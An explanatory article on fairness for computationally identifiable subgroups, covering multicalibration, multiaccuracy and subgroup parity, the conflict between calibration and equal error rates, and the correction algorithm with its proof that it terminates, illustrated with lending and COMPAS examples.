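# Fairness for computationally identifiable subgroups: protecting every group a bounded class of functions can detect

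## Why a fixed list of protected groups is not enough

Fairness for computationally identifiable subgroups is a family of requirements on systems that make predictions about people. Under each requirement, a condition such as accurate scores or equal acceptance rates must hold for every sufficiently large group that a chosen collection of simple functions can pick out of the data. Two teams of computer scientists independently proposed the idea in November 2017 in response to the standard fairness check, which compares results across a short list of groups, usually races and sexes.

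### Predictors, calibration and the usual check

Banks, hospitals and courts use systems that estimate the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, a patient has a disease, or a defendant will commit another crime. A predictor is a function that takes an individual's data and returns a score between 0 and 1, which its users read as the probability of the outcome. Nobody can check a score against the true probability, because we only observe the outcome, such as whether an applicant repays. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey by Gopalan and Hu (2025), discusses two alternatives, which are to choose the predictor with the smallest average penalty for wrong predictions or to require calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days for which the forecast was 60%, and likewise for every other number the forecaster uses. In symbols,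 with p(x) for the score and y for the outcome (1 or 0), calibration means that E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every score v.

Calibrated scores are useful for making decisions. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 0.1 and going without one on a wet day means a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain should carry the umbrella whenever that chance was at least 10%. Gopalan and Hu point out that someone with only a calibrated forecast should follow the same rule, and can expect the same loss as if the forecast probabilities were the true ones. But calibration is a weak requirement. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. Calibration also averages over everyone, so a disease predictor can be almost perfectly calibrated while its scores are badly wrong for a small group of patients with a particular medical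 history.

The usual remedy is to fix a small number of groups in advance, choose a statistic, and require it to be roughly equal across them (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018, *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*). For a classifier, which outputs yes or no, the statistic may be the share of people it accepts, or its false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom it marks as having it. For scores, the check is often calibration by race. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) applies this check to COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The tool is fair by this test in data from Broward County, Florida, where 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of seven reoffended.

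Some rules go further. New York City requires a yearly audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor must compare selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). The minimum requirement covers no other attributes, so even this list is short and fixed in advance.

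### A classifier that is fair to each race and each sex

Kearns and colleagues give a small example of what a check on single attributes can miss. In a population where race (Black or white) and sex (male or female) are independent and evenly split, a classifier accepts only Black men and white women. Its acceptance rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but 0% for Black women and white men.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
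|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares races finds that 50% of each receive a positive decision, and an auditor who compares sexes finds the same. But black women and white men never receive one. If the true outcome is a coin flip unrelated to race or sex, the false positive rate is also 50% for each race and each sex, but either 0% or 100% for each combination of the two. The paper calls this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party, though the unfairness can arise unintentionally.

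A court had faced the same pattern four decades earlier, when five Black women sued General Motors over layoffs by seniority. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, recounts that the company had hired no Black women before 1964 and that all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a later recession. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri considered sex and race separately. It found no sex discrimination because General Motors had employed women for years before 1964, though Crenshaw notes that those women were white. It dismissed the race claim so that the plaintiffs could join another race suit against the company. It refused to treat Black women as a separate class because it feared creating new classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and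 combination". An appeals court later upheld part of the ruling for other reasons and reversed part.

The judge was right about the arithmetic. Kearns and colleagues count 2^d groups for d protected attributes, so ten attributes already give 1,024. They also cite Facebook, which accepted this consequence. Its hate speech rules, as ProPublica reported them in 2017, protected any group defined by a combination of protected attributes, including Black women.

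### A lender whose scores are correct on average

A predictor can also fail people within a listed group who, unlike those defined by a combination of race and sex, share no name that a regulator would think to list. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a lender that predicts mortgage repayment. In one protected community, people are poorer and, on average, unlikely to repay. A learning algorithm optimized for the lender's returns may distinguish good risks from bad ones only in other groups, where doing so is more profitable, and give every member of this community the same low score. If that score equals the community's average repayment rate, it is perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole.

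Suppose the community has 1,000 applicants, 200 with a 90% chance of repaying and 800 with a 15% chance. About 300 will repay, so giving everyone a score of 0.30 is correct on average. A lender that requires 0.70 then refuses all 1,000. The score is 60 percentage points too low for the 200 applicants likely to repay, and no check on the community as a whole can detect this error. If the community already has few borrowers, the refusals keep the number low.

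Here the cause is neglect, but a decision maker can also discriminate this way deliberately. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants and so scores everyone by zip code alone. Suppose Black and white applicants from the same zip code default about equally often, and Black applicants mostly live where defaults are common. The scores are then calibrated by race, and the bank can cite them when it refuses nearly every Black applicant, including those it would have approved after a fuller look at their finances. Calibrated scores can also be designed to favour a group. In an example from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, 20% of white and 20% of Black defendants reoffend, and a court detains anyone whose risk exceeds 30%. The decision maker sorts Black defendants carefully into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but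 gives every white defendant the average, 20%. All the scores are calibrated, yet the court detains some Black defendants and no white ones. Someone who sees only scores and outcomes cannot tell such a design from an honest estimate. To detect it, an auditor has to use other data to examine smaller groups among the people who share a score.

### What a longer list turns up

Whether COMPAS passes a calibration test depends on which groups are listed. In the Broward County records, it passes for race but fails for sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports that fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five.

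*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) searches for bias without a fixed list of groups. A group can be defined by any set of values for each attribute, so four attributes with five values each give about a million groups. The method finds the group whose actual outcomes differ most from the predictions, without trying every group. It then simulates data from an unbiased predictor to judge whether chance alone could produce so large a gap. On 6,172 defendants, the scan found no significant bias along racial lines, but it found that defendants with more than five prior offences reoffended more often than predicted (72% actual against 60% predicted) and those with none less often (29% against 38%). After correcting for this, Zhang and Neill scanned again and found that men under 25 (1,101 defendants) reoffended more often than predicted (60% against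 50%), while women charged with a misdemeanour in five of the ten score bands (202 defendants) reoffended less often (21% against 38%).

The result on women is the less reliable of the two, because the group is small and its five bands (2, 3, 6, 9 and 10) form no evident pattern. Kearns and colleagues object to the method because a search through all possible groups tests so many hypotheses that it risks fitting noise. Zhang and Neill did hold out half of the data in their wider tests on several datasets, and in that half the significant groups showed bias in the same direction, but less of it. The method therefore finds real errors but overstates their size, and probably overstates it more when it has more groups to choose from.

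### Why nobody can protect every subset

If fairness were required for every subset of the population, only a predictor that foresaw every outcome could comply. The people a classifier gets wrong are themselves a subset, and the classifier is wrong about all of them. Kearns and colleagues conclude that any imperfect classifier would therefore count as unfair. The same problem arises for scores that predict loan repayment. Applicants who repaid have a repayment rate of 100%, so their average score would have to be 1, and the average score of those who defaulted would have to be 0.

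Even perfect knowledge of the probabilities would not be enough, as an example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues shows. A year ahead, a forecaster gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B, matching the forecast. The mayor of A still complains that her city's two sunny days were as sunny as any in B, yet were given a much higher chance of rain. But nothing distinguished those two days from the other eight until they arrived.

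Comparing scores with true probabilities instead of outcomes does not make it feasible to protect every subset. A single person is also a subset, so every individual's score would have to equal that individual's true probability. These probabilities cannot be determined from a sample in which each person appears once, with one yes or no attached. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues write that protecting every subpopulation "would essentially require perfect predictions".

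### Groups that a bounded class can pick out

We still need to distinguish groups that a learning algorithm should have detected from groups that can be identified only in hindsight. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a dispute in which an auditor, after the outcomes are known, finds a group that did better than its scores predicted. The algorithm may have overlooked these people's prospects, or they may have been lucky. The researchers hold the algorithm accountable for a group if, and only if, somebody could have identified it efficiently from the available data before the outcomes were known. City A's sunny days fail that test. The lender's 200 good risks pass it if a simple rule can identify them from information in their files, such as savings and a steady job. The lender had that information and could have used it, so it can't attribute their low scores to bad luck.

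A group class makes "could have identified" precise. It is a collection of functions, each of which takes an individual's data and returns 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. The class is bounded, meaning that there is a limit on how complicated its functions can be. The simplest useful choice is the class of conjunctions, which join a few conditions with "and", such as "female and under 25 and renting and without previous loans". Twenty yes-or-no attributes give 87,440 conjunctions of one to four conditions. That is far fewer than the number of subsets of just a hundred people, which exceeds 10^30, and nearly all of those subsets follow no rule that anyone could state in advance.

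Small decision trees can describe more groups. A decision tree is a sequence of questions in which each answer determines the next question, so a single group can contain both young renters with savings and older owners without debts. Limiting the tree's depth limits the number of questions. Circuits, which combine "and", "or" and "not" gates, are more general still. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Any computation that a computer can finish in a reasonable number of steps has a circuit of reasonable size, so the class of all such circuits would cover every group anyone could feasibly detect. A richer class gives a stronger guarantee, but searching it for a mistreated group can become very hard.

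Groups in a class may overlap, but each must make up some minimum share of the population, because a rate measured on three people is unreliable. Their definitions need not involve race or sex. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow functions of any attribute in the data, whereas Kearns and colleagues use only attributes that someone has designated as protected. Only the broader choice helps the lender's good risks, who can be identified by their savings but not by their race. Neither choice helps if the files contain nothing that distinguishes good risks from bad.

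### Origins, and the place between groups and individuals

The two founding papers define fairness for these groups differently. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, at Stanford University and the Weizmann Institute, want scores to be calibrated within every group, which they call multicalibration. Kearns and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania and Microsoft Research, want yes-or-no decisions to have nearly equal acceptance rates or false positive rates across groups. Kearns's team regards the two requirements as complementary. Hébert-Johnson's team is warier of equal error rates, because when groups differ in underlying risk, as the two cities do, even a predictor that uses the true probabilities will produce unequal error rates. Both papers go beyond their closest predecessor, Zhang and Neill's scan, by showing how to train a system that meets the requirement as well as how to test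 one.

Each team presents its proposal as a middle course between group fairness, which equalizes statistics across a few listed groups, and a much stricter ideal called individual fairness. That ideal comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which showed that equal acceptance rates can coexist with blatant unfairness to individuals. The paper required instead that similar people receive similar treatment. Formally, a distance d(x, y) measures how much two people differ for the task at hand, and the probability of each outcome may differ between x and y by no more than d(x, y). This definition is hard to apply because someone has to decide how alike any two loan applicants are, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying such a measure one of the most challenging aspects of their framework.

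A group class avoids that question by testing predictions against recorded outcomes. The richness of the class determines where the requirement falls between the two ideals. A class with one function for each race and each sex reproduces the old list, while a class that could single out every person would require a correct probability for each. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), a sequel by three of multicalibration's four inventors, applies the same compromise to the original ideal. It requires that similar subpopulations receive similar treatment, and needs only a small random sample of the distances between people.

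## The definitions: what must hold on every detectable group

A fairness requirement combines a class of groups to protect with a condition that must hold for each group. Multiaccuracy, multicalibration and calibrated multiaccuracy compare a predictor's scores with people's outcomes, while subgroup parity compares the decisions that different groups receive.

One example can show how all of these work. A lender has 1,000 applicants from the same community. Half of them have a steady record of paying rent, and 80% of these 500 will repay a loan. The other 500 have no such record, and 20% of them will repay. In all, 500 of the 1,000 applicants will repay, and the lender gives every applicant a score of 0.5.

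As before, p(x) is the score for an individual with data x, and y is the outcome (here 1 for repayment and 0 for default). Each function c in the group class C defines the group of individuals with c(x) = 1. The true probability p*(x) is the chance that y = 1 given x.

### Multiaccuracy

A predictor is multiaccurate if its average score is close to the outcome rate in every group that makes up at least a share γ of the population. For every such c in C,

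|E[p(x) − y | c(x) = 1]| ≤ α.

The lender passes if the class contains only the community as a whole, since the average score and the repayment rate are both 0.5. With the same scores and applicants, the lender can fail if the class also contains a function that picks out community members with a steady rent record. Their average score is still 0.5 but their repayment rate is 0.8, so the error is 0.3 and the lender fails for any α below 0.3. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a more extreme example, in which half of a group is certain to have the outcome and the other half is certain not to.

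The class doesn't need to include the applicants without a rent record as a third group. The scores imply 250 repayments among the steady renters, but there will be 400. Since the total for the community is right, the scores must imply 150 too many among the applicants without a rent record. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) describes this geometrically. If α is zero, the predictor's error is at right angles to every function in the class, and therefore to every sum or difference of those functions. So the average score is also right for any group built by adding and subtracting groups in the class.

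Recent papers often multiply a group's error by its share of the population instead of setting a minimum group size. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) writes the requirement as |E[c(x)(y − p(x))]| ≤ ε, where the left side is this product. If the 1,000 applicants are a tenth of everyone who applies to this lender, then the steady renters are a twentieth, and their error of 0.3 counts as only 0.015. The lender would pass with ε at 0.02. Guaranteeing an error of at most α in every group whose share is at least γ requires an ε no larger than α times γ.

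### Multicalibration

Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. Suppose the lender gives a score of 0.3 to applicants with odd file numbers and 0.7 to those with even ones, and that each half contains 250 steady renters. The repayment rate is 0.5 in both halves. The average score for the community is also 0.5, so multiaccuracy on the community still holds. But a bank that lends at 0.6 or above accepts the applicants with even numbers and refuses those with odd ones, though both halves are equally likely to repay. A check for multiaccuracy could detect this only if some function in the class picked out odd file numbers.

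Multicalibration exposes it by sorting the members of each group according to their scores. For every c in C with a share of at least γ, and every score v,

|E[y | c(x) = 1, p(x) = v] − v| ≤ α.

In the community, half of the applicants with a score of 0.3 repay, and so do half of those with 0.7. Both errors are 0.2, so the lender fails if α is 0.1. Unlike the definition used here, the one in the founding paper exempts up to a fraction α of each group and compares scores with true probabilities instead of outcomes. The second difference matters little in a large group. If 1,000 people each have a 50% chance of repaying, the share who repay will usually be within about three percentage points of 50%.

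The exemption exists because a score that only three people share can't be tested. If a predictor can give any number between 0 and 1, every applicant may have a different score. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore divide the range into bins of width λ. With λ and α both at 0.1, there are ten bins, centred on 0.05, 0.15 and so on. Within each group and each bin, the average score must be within α of the average true probability, unless the bin holds less than a fraction αλ of the group. For the community, that is fewer than ten people. Ten such bins would exempt fewer than 100 people, within the allowed 10%. Replacing all the scores in a bin with one value changes no score by more than λ, so the rounded predictor meets the original definition with an error of at most α + λ, here 0.2. Narrower bins allow more varied scores but take more data and computation to check.

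The allowed error is also relative to the number of people in the bin. If it were relative to the whole population, a predictor could meet the requirement with bad scores spread over many values, because too few people would have each score for its error to exceed the limit. The size-weighted version in the 2026 paper by Casacuberta and colleagues instead prevents this by adding up the errors at all scores. For each group, it multiplies the group's share of the population by its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and outcome rate, and requires the product to be at most ε. For the lender who uses file numbers, the ECE within the community is 0.2.

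Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, use a general form that covers all these versions. Each test consists of a group function c and a function w that assigns a weight to each score, and the requirement is

|E[c(x) · w(p(x)) · (y − p(x))]| ≤ ε for every c and every w.

If w is always 1, this is multiaccuracy. If each w is 1 inside one bin and 0 elsewhere, it is multicalibration with bins. If w can be any function with values between −1 and 1, the worst choice is +1 where scores are too low and −1 where they are too high, and the gaps then add up to the ECE. Multicalibration is thus multiaccuracy on a larger class, whose groups depend on people's scores as well as their data (for example, "steady renters with a score of 0.3").

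The table applies both requirements to three lenders. Each entry is the largest error in any group of the class, ignoring exemptions.

| Scores for the 1,000 applicants | Multiaccuracy, community only | Multicalibration, community only | Multiaccuracy, steady renters added | Multicalibration, steady renters added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 by file number | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
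| 0.8 with a rent record, 0.2 without | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.5 in the second row comes from steady renters with odd file numbers, who have a score of 0.3 and repay 80% of the time.

### Calibrated multiaccuracy

Calibrated multiaccuracy combines multiaccuracy on every group in the class with calibration over the whole population. It does not require calibration within each group, so errors in one group can offset errors in another. Suppose the lender who uses file numbers also serves a second community of 1,000. There, 500 applicants have a score of 0.3 and 10% of them repay, while the other 500 have a score of 0.7 and 90% repay. Across both communities, 300 of the 1,000 applicants with a score of 0.3 repay, as do 700 of the 1,000 with a score of 0.7. The scores are perfectly calibrated overall, and the average score of 0.5 is correct for each community. Yet within each community every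 score is wrong by 20 percentage points, because the scores separate applicants with the same prospects in the first and understate a real difference in the second.

Multicalibration would rule this out. It also implies calibrated multiaccuracy if the class includes the whole population as a group. The 2025 paper by Casacuberta and colleagues ranks the requirements in three tiers and calls the middle one, calibrated multiaccuracy, "the Goldilocks zone". Calibrated multiaccuracy is only slightly harder to achieve than multiaccuracy, and it is enough for several guarantees about later decisions that researchers had previously derived only from multicalibration. These advantages concern learning and computation, and they don't help a member of the first community who has a score of 0.3.

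### Subgroup parity

Kearns and colleagues start from a classifier D, which accepts a person (D = 1) or refuses (D = 0). Parity of decision rates requires, for every group function g in the class,

Pr[g(x) = 1] × |Pr[D = 1] − Pr[D = 1 | g(x) = 1]| ≤ ε.

The first factor is the group's share of the population. The second is the gap between the group's acceptance rate and everyone's. Parity of false positive rates has the same form but counts only people without the outcome:

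Pr[g(x) = 1, y = 0] × |Pr[D = 1 | y = 0] − Pr[D = 1 | g(x) = 1, y = 0]| ≤ ε.

Kearns and colleagues write γ for the bound on the right. In their example of a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, Black women make up a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points below the average, so the product is 0.125. If the outcome is a coin flip, only the half of them with negative outcomes count towards the false positive condition, and the value falls to 0.0625.

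Weighting by group size gives smaller groups less protection. With ε at 0.01, a group's acceptance rate may differ from the average by two percentage points if the group is half the population, and by ten points if it is a tenth. A group of 1% or less can never violate the condition, even if the classifier rejects all its members. Kearns and colleagues defend this on the grounds that rates for small groups are statistically unreliable. Multicalibration, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define it, instead gives every group above a population share γ the same error bound α and gives smaller groups no guarantee. A small minority just above γ is therefore better off under multicalibration, provided there is enough data to enforce α for a group of that size.

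Parity can reverse the ranking of the lenders in the table. If the 1,000 applicants are the whole population and a loan requires a score of 0.7, the lender with accurate scores accepts all 500 steady renters and nobody else. Their acceptance rate is 50 points above the average and they are half the population, so if the class contains this group, the first condition gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Of the 500 people who will default, the lender accepts 100, all of them steady renters. These 100 are a tenth of the population, and their acceptance rate is 80 points above the 20% rate for all defaulters, so the second condition gives 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. The lender that gives everyone a score of 0.5 refuses all 1,000 applicants, so both conditions give 0 for every group in any class.

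In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) had already raised two objections to requiring equal decision rates between two groups. First, a lender can satisfy the condition by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without ill intent when there is little training data on the second group. Second, if the groups default at different rates, the condition forbids a lender from accepting exactly those who will repay. Requiring equal false positive rates avoids the second objection, because a classifier that makes no mistakes has a false positive rate of zero in every group.

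### What a larger class changes

Adding groups makes every requirement stricter, but different requirements push predictors in different directions. The true probabilities p* are multicalibrated on every class, however large, so adding groups can never make multicalibration impossible in principle. It can only rule out predictors that differ from p*. Once the class includes every group, only p* remains, up to the allowed error.

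A score can be multicalibrated on a limited class of groups and still predict far worse than the data allow. In an extreme case from the 2026 paper by Casacuberta and colleagues, there are k yes-or-no attributes, every combination is equally common, and the outcome occurs exactly when an odd number of the answers are "yes". Anyone with the full data could predict every outcome with certainty, but any group defined by fewer than k of the attributes has an outcome rate of exactly 50%. A score of 0.5 for everyone is therefore multicalibrated with zero error on all conjunctions of up to k − 1 attributes. If the class also includes conjunctions of k attributes, the multicalibration error rises to 0.5.

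If the class contained every function of every attribute, parity would require equal decision rates across all possible groups, so a lender would have to accept every applicant with the same probability, regardless of their data. Equal false positive rates would require the same, except for applicants who are certain to repay, since they cannot be false positives. A lender could use such a rule but would have no reason to collect data such as rent records.

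This gives Kearns and colleagues a reason to define groups by protected attributes alone. A rent record is not protected, so the lender may treat steady renters differently. The condition still limits the use of rent records indirectly. If 350 of the community's 500 women and 150 of its 500 men have a steady record, the accurate lender accepts 70% of the women and 30% of the men. The value for each sex is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, and the lender fails for any smaller ε. The restriction to protected attributes also suits an outside auditor. In the model of Kearns and colleagues, the auditor sees protected attributes, outcomes and decisions, but may not know what else a company uses, such as consumer data it has bought.

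Hébert-Johnson and colleagues can safely build groups from all the attributes, because accurate predictions for steady renters don't conflict with accurate predictions for women. They say this also has a legal advantage, because their method treats race or sex like any other attribute and doesn't single out groups for special treatment, which would be illegal in some contexts. But the method still needs information about protected attributes, because no function of the data can pick out a racial group if the data contain neither race nor anything that reveals it.

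### Calibration against equal error rates

When the two founding papers appeared, researchers already knew that calibration and equal error rates conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions for two groups. Scores must be calibrated within each group, and the average score must be the same in both groups among people with the outcome and also among people without it. The last two conditions, called balance, extend equal false negative and false positive rates from decisions to scores. The paper proves that all three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups (equal base rates).

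The reason takes only a little algebra. Let b be a group's base rate, m₁ the average score of its members with the outcome, and m₀ the average score of those without. The group's average score is b·m₁ + (1 − b)·m₀, and calibration makes this equal to b. Rearranging gives

b(1 − m₁) = (1 − b)m₀.

In other words, the total amount by which scores fall short of 1 for people with the outcome equals the total amount by which they exceed 0 for people without it. Balance requires m₁ and m₀ to be the same in both groups. If m₀ is above zero, the equation fixes b, so the groups must have equal base rates. If m₀ is zero, m₁ must be 1, and every prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that approximate versions of the three conditions can hold together only when the data are close to one of these two cases.

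The argument uses calibration only to ensure that the average score in each group is correct. Multiaccuracy on the two groups is therefore enough to create the conflict. A richer class creates more conflicts because it will almost always contain groups with different base rates, such as the steady renters and the other applicants. Groups on official lists can also have different base rates. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) notes that in criminal justice, base rates differ far more between men and women than between any races.

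Decisions face a similar constraint. Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), considers the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of people marked as high risk who go on to have the outcome. With FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, any classifier satisfies

FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, at least one of the error rates must differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this conflict with base rates of 50% and 30%. With 1,000 people in each group, a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40%, the tool marks 500 people in the first group as high risk, including 200 of the 500 who will not reoffend, which is a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, it marks 300 people, including 120 of the 700 who will not reoffend, so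 the false positive rate is only 17%, although a high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups.

The dispute over COMPAS followed this pattern. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* recounts that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants higher risk twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which sold the tool, answered that its predictions were correct about 60% of the time for both races. Chouldechova later reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often for both. The share of correct predictions then stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, but the same score no longer meant the same risk for both races.

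*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), by Pleiss and colleagues, offers a partial compromise that keeps calibration and equalizes either one error rate or a weighted sum of the two across groups. The method randomly replaces some predictions for the group with the better predictions with that group's base rate. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated solution has lower error. However, the method makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and equalizing one error rate widens the gap in the other rate. If the original predictions are barely better than the base rate, there may be no solution.

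### Two readings of an unequal error rate

The two founding papers use different quantities because they aim to detect different failures. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues want to prevent errors that arise while an algorithm learns from data. They measure a predictor against p*, so they can't use a requirement that p* itself violates. The accurate forecasts for their two cities, 80% and 20%, violate balance. The forecaster could have achieved balance only by giving both cities the same forecast, such as 50%, which would have been off by 30 percentage points in each.

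In a medical example with higher stakes, a genomics company predicts customers' risk of Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder that is rare in general but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. To equalize false positive rates, the company might have to lower the predicted risk for Ashkenazi customers, who need the warning most. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also don't want the company to rely on ancestry alone. Multicalibration would require it to look for differences in risk within both populations and predict accurately in each, even if more Ashkenazi customers then receive false alarms.

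They add that equal error rates can become less fair as the class grows. Suppose the strongest students in one population apply to study engineering, and the strongest in another apply to study business. Accurate predictions of success might be balanced between the two populations as a whole. Forcing balance separately among engineering applicants and among business applicants would then hurt qualified students in both populations. This objection applies directly to subgroup parity for error rates, but only if the class can distinguish engineering applicants from business applicants, which a class built on protected attributes alone could not do.

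Kearns and colleagues focus on decisions, and on checks that need no assumptions about the population. An auditor can compare false positive rates using only decisions and outcomes, without the scores. Calibration also lets the user of a score choose any cut-off, whereas a false positive rate measures how the chosen cut-off affected people.

Hardt and colleagues give the fullest case for equal error rates. Their main condition, equalized odds, requires equal false positive and equal true positive rates in every protected group. A weaker one, equal opportunity, requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group. A calibrated lender with poor data on one group can refuse many applicants in it who would repay, and they suffer for its uncertain predictions. Under equalized odds, the lender cannot exploit its better predictions for the majority until it predicts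 equally well for everyone. Its poor predictions then cost the lender money, and it can reduce that cost by collecting better data. Srebro told ProPublica that without such a requirement, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". Some advocates also see equal error rates as a deliberate correction for past injustice.

Kleinberg and colleagues take no side between balance and calibration, but they explain why balance matters to individuals. If people without the outcome get higher scores in one group than in another, those in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Calibration within groups also matters to individuals, because without it a judge has reason to treat two defendants with the same score differently according to their race. Hellman, a legal scholar, argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the two measures are relevant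 to different questions. Calibration concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns what to do. She does not think unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, but she sees a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a reason to suspect biased data or an algorithm that compounds an earlier injustice.

Such a suspicion can be mistaken, as with the two cities, because the weather records are not biased against city A. It can also be right, as with the lender who gives a whole community the same low score and so refuses even the applicants who would have repaid. Error rates alone do not distinguish the two cases, but multicalibration does if the class contains a function that picks out the good risks. Even then, which measure matters more depends partly on the consequences of a mistake. *Data Governance for Generative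 and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that only leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician reads against a single threshold.

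## Proofs that such a predictor exists, and how it is built

A multicalibrated predictor exists for every class of groups, since the true probabilities p* are always multicalibrated, but a lender can't observe p*. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove the more useful result that a limited number of simple corrections can turn any predictor into one that is multicalibrated on a given class. Their proof consists of an algorithm and an argument that it must stop.

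### The correction algorithm

The algorithm needs a group class, an allowed error α, a minimum group share γ and a bin width λ. It can start from a model that a bank already uses, or from a score of 0.5 for everyone. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a group and a score bin, and collect the group's members whose scores lie in that bin. Skip the bin if it holds less than a fraction αλ of the group.
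2. Compare these people's average score with the share of them who have the outcome.
3. If the two differ by more than α, add the difference to each of their scores, cutting off any result below 0 or above 1.
4. Move on to the next bin or group, and stop after a full pass without corrections.

At the end, everyone in a bin receives the bin's average score.

In this example, the 1,000 applicants from earlier are the whole population, α and λ are both 0.1, and every score starts at 0.5. As before, the community as a whole passes, but the 500 steady renters, 80% of whom repay, fail. The algorithm raises the steady renters' scores by 0.3, to 0.8.

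This correction lowers the squared error, the average of (p(x) − y)². At a score of 0.5, every applicant contributes 0.25, whether or not they repay. At 0.8, a steady renter contributes 0.04 if they repay and 0.64 if they default, which averages 0.16 when 80% repay. The other 500 applicants still contribute 0.25 each, so the average over all 1,000 falls from 0.25 to 0.205. The drop of 0.045 equals the share of people corrected times the square of the shift, or 0.5 × 0.3².

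Correcting one group's scores can make another's less accurate. Suppose the class also contains the self-employed, who include 100 of the steady renters (60 of whom repay) and 100 of the other applicants (40 of whom repay). At a score of 0.5 this group passes, since 100 of its 200 members repay. The correction for steady renters then raises the score of the 100 self-employed steady renters to 0.8, although only 60 of them repay. Their score was 10 percentage points too low and is now 20 points too high, so the algorithm has to correct it again. The full run takes four corrections.

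| Whose scores change | Old score | Repayment rate | New score | Squared error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steady renters | 0.5 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.205 |
| 100 self-employed with a score of 0.8 | 0.8 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.201 |
| 500 community members with a score of 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.156 |
| 100 self-employed with a score of 0.2 | 0.2 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.152 |

The third correction changes the scores of the applicants without a rent record, although no function in the class picks them out. By then they are the only community members who still have a score of 0.5, so the algorithm can find them by their score. After the fourth correction, 400 applicants have a score of 0.8 and a repayment rate of 85%, and another 400 have a score of 0.2 and a rate of 15%. The errors for both groups are smaller than α, so the algorithm stops.

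### Why the algorithm stops

Every correction lowers the squared error, so the algorithm cannot cycle, even if one correction spoils another.

Suppose a set of people makes up a share s of the population, and let d be their outcome rate minus their average score. Adding δ to a person's score p lowers their squared error by 2δ(y − p) − δ², where y is their outcome. The average reduction within the set is 2δd − δ², which equals d² when δ = d. Averaged over the whole population, the reduction is s × d². If the change pushes a score below 0 or above 1, resetting it to the nearest of those limits brings it closer to the outcome.

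In practice, the algorithm only has estimates of the outcome rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues assume that each estimate is within α/4 of the true rate, and they let the algorithm correct some gaps as small as α/2. They show that a correction still lowers the squared error within the set by at least α²/16. The smallest set that the algorithm corrects is a fraction αλ of a group that is itself a fraction γ of the population. Each correction therefore lowers the overall squared error by at least

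α²/16 × αλγ = α³λγ/16.

The squared error starts at 1 or less and never falls below 0, so the algorithm makes at most 16/(α³λγ) corrections. If λ equals α, this bound is of order 1/(α⁴γ).

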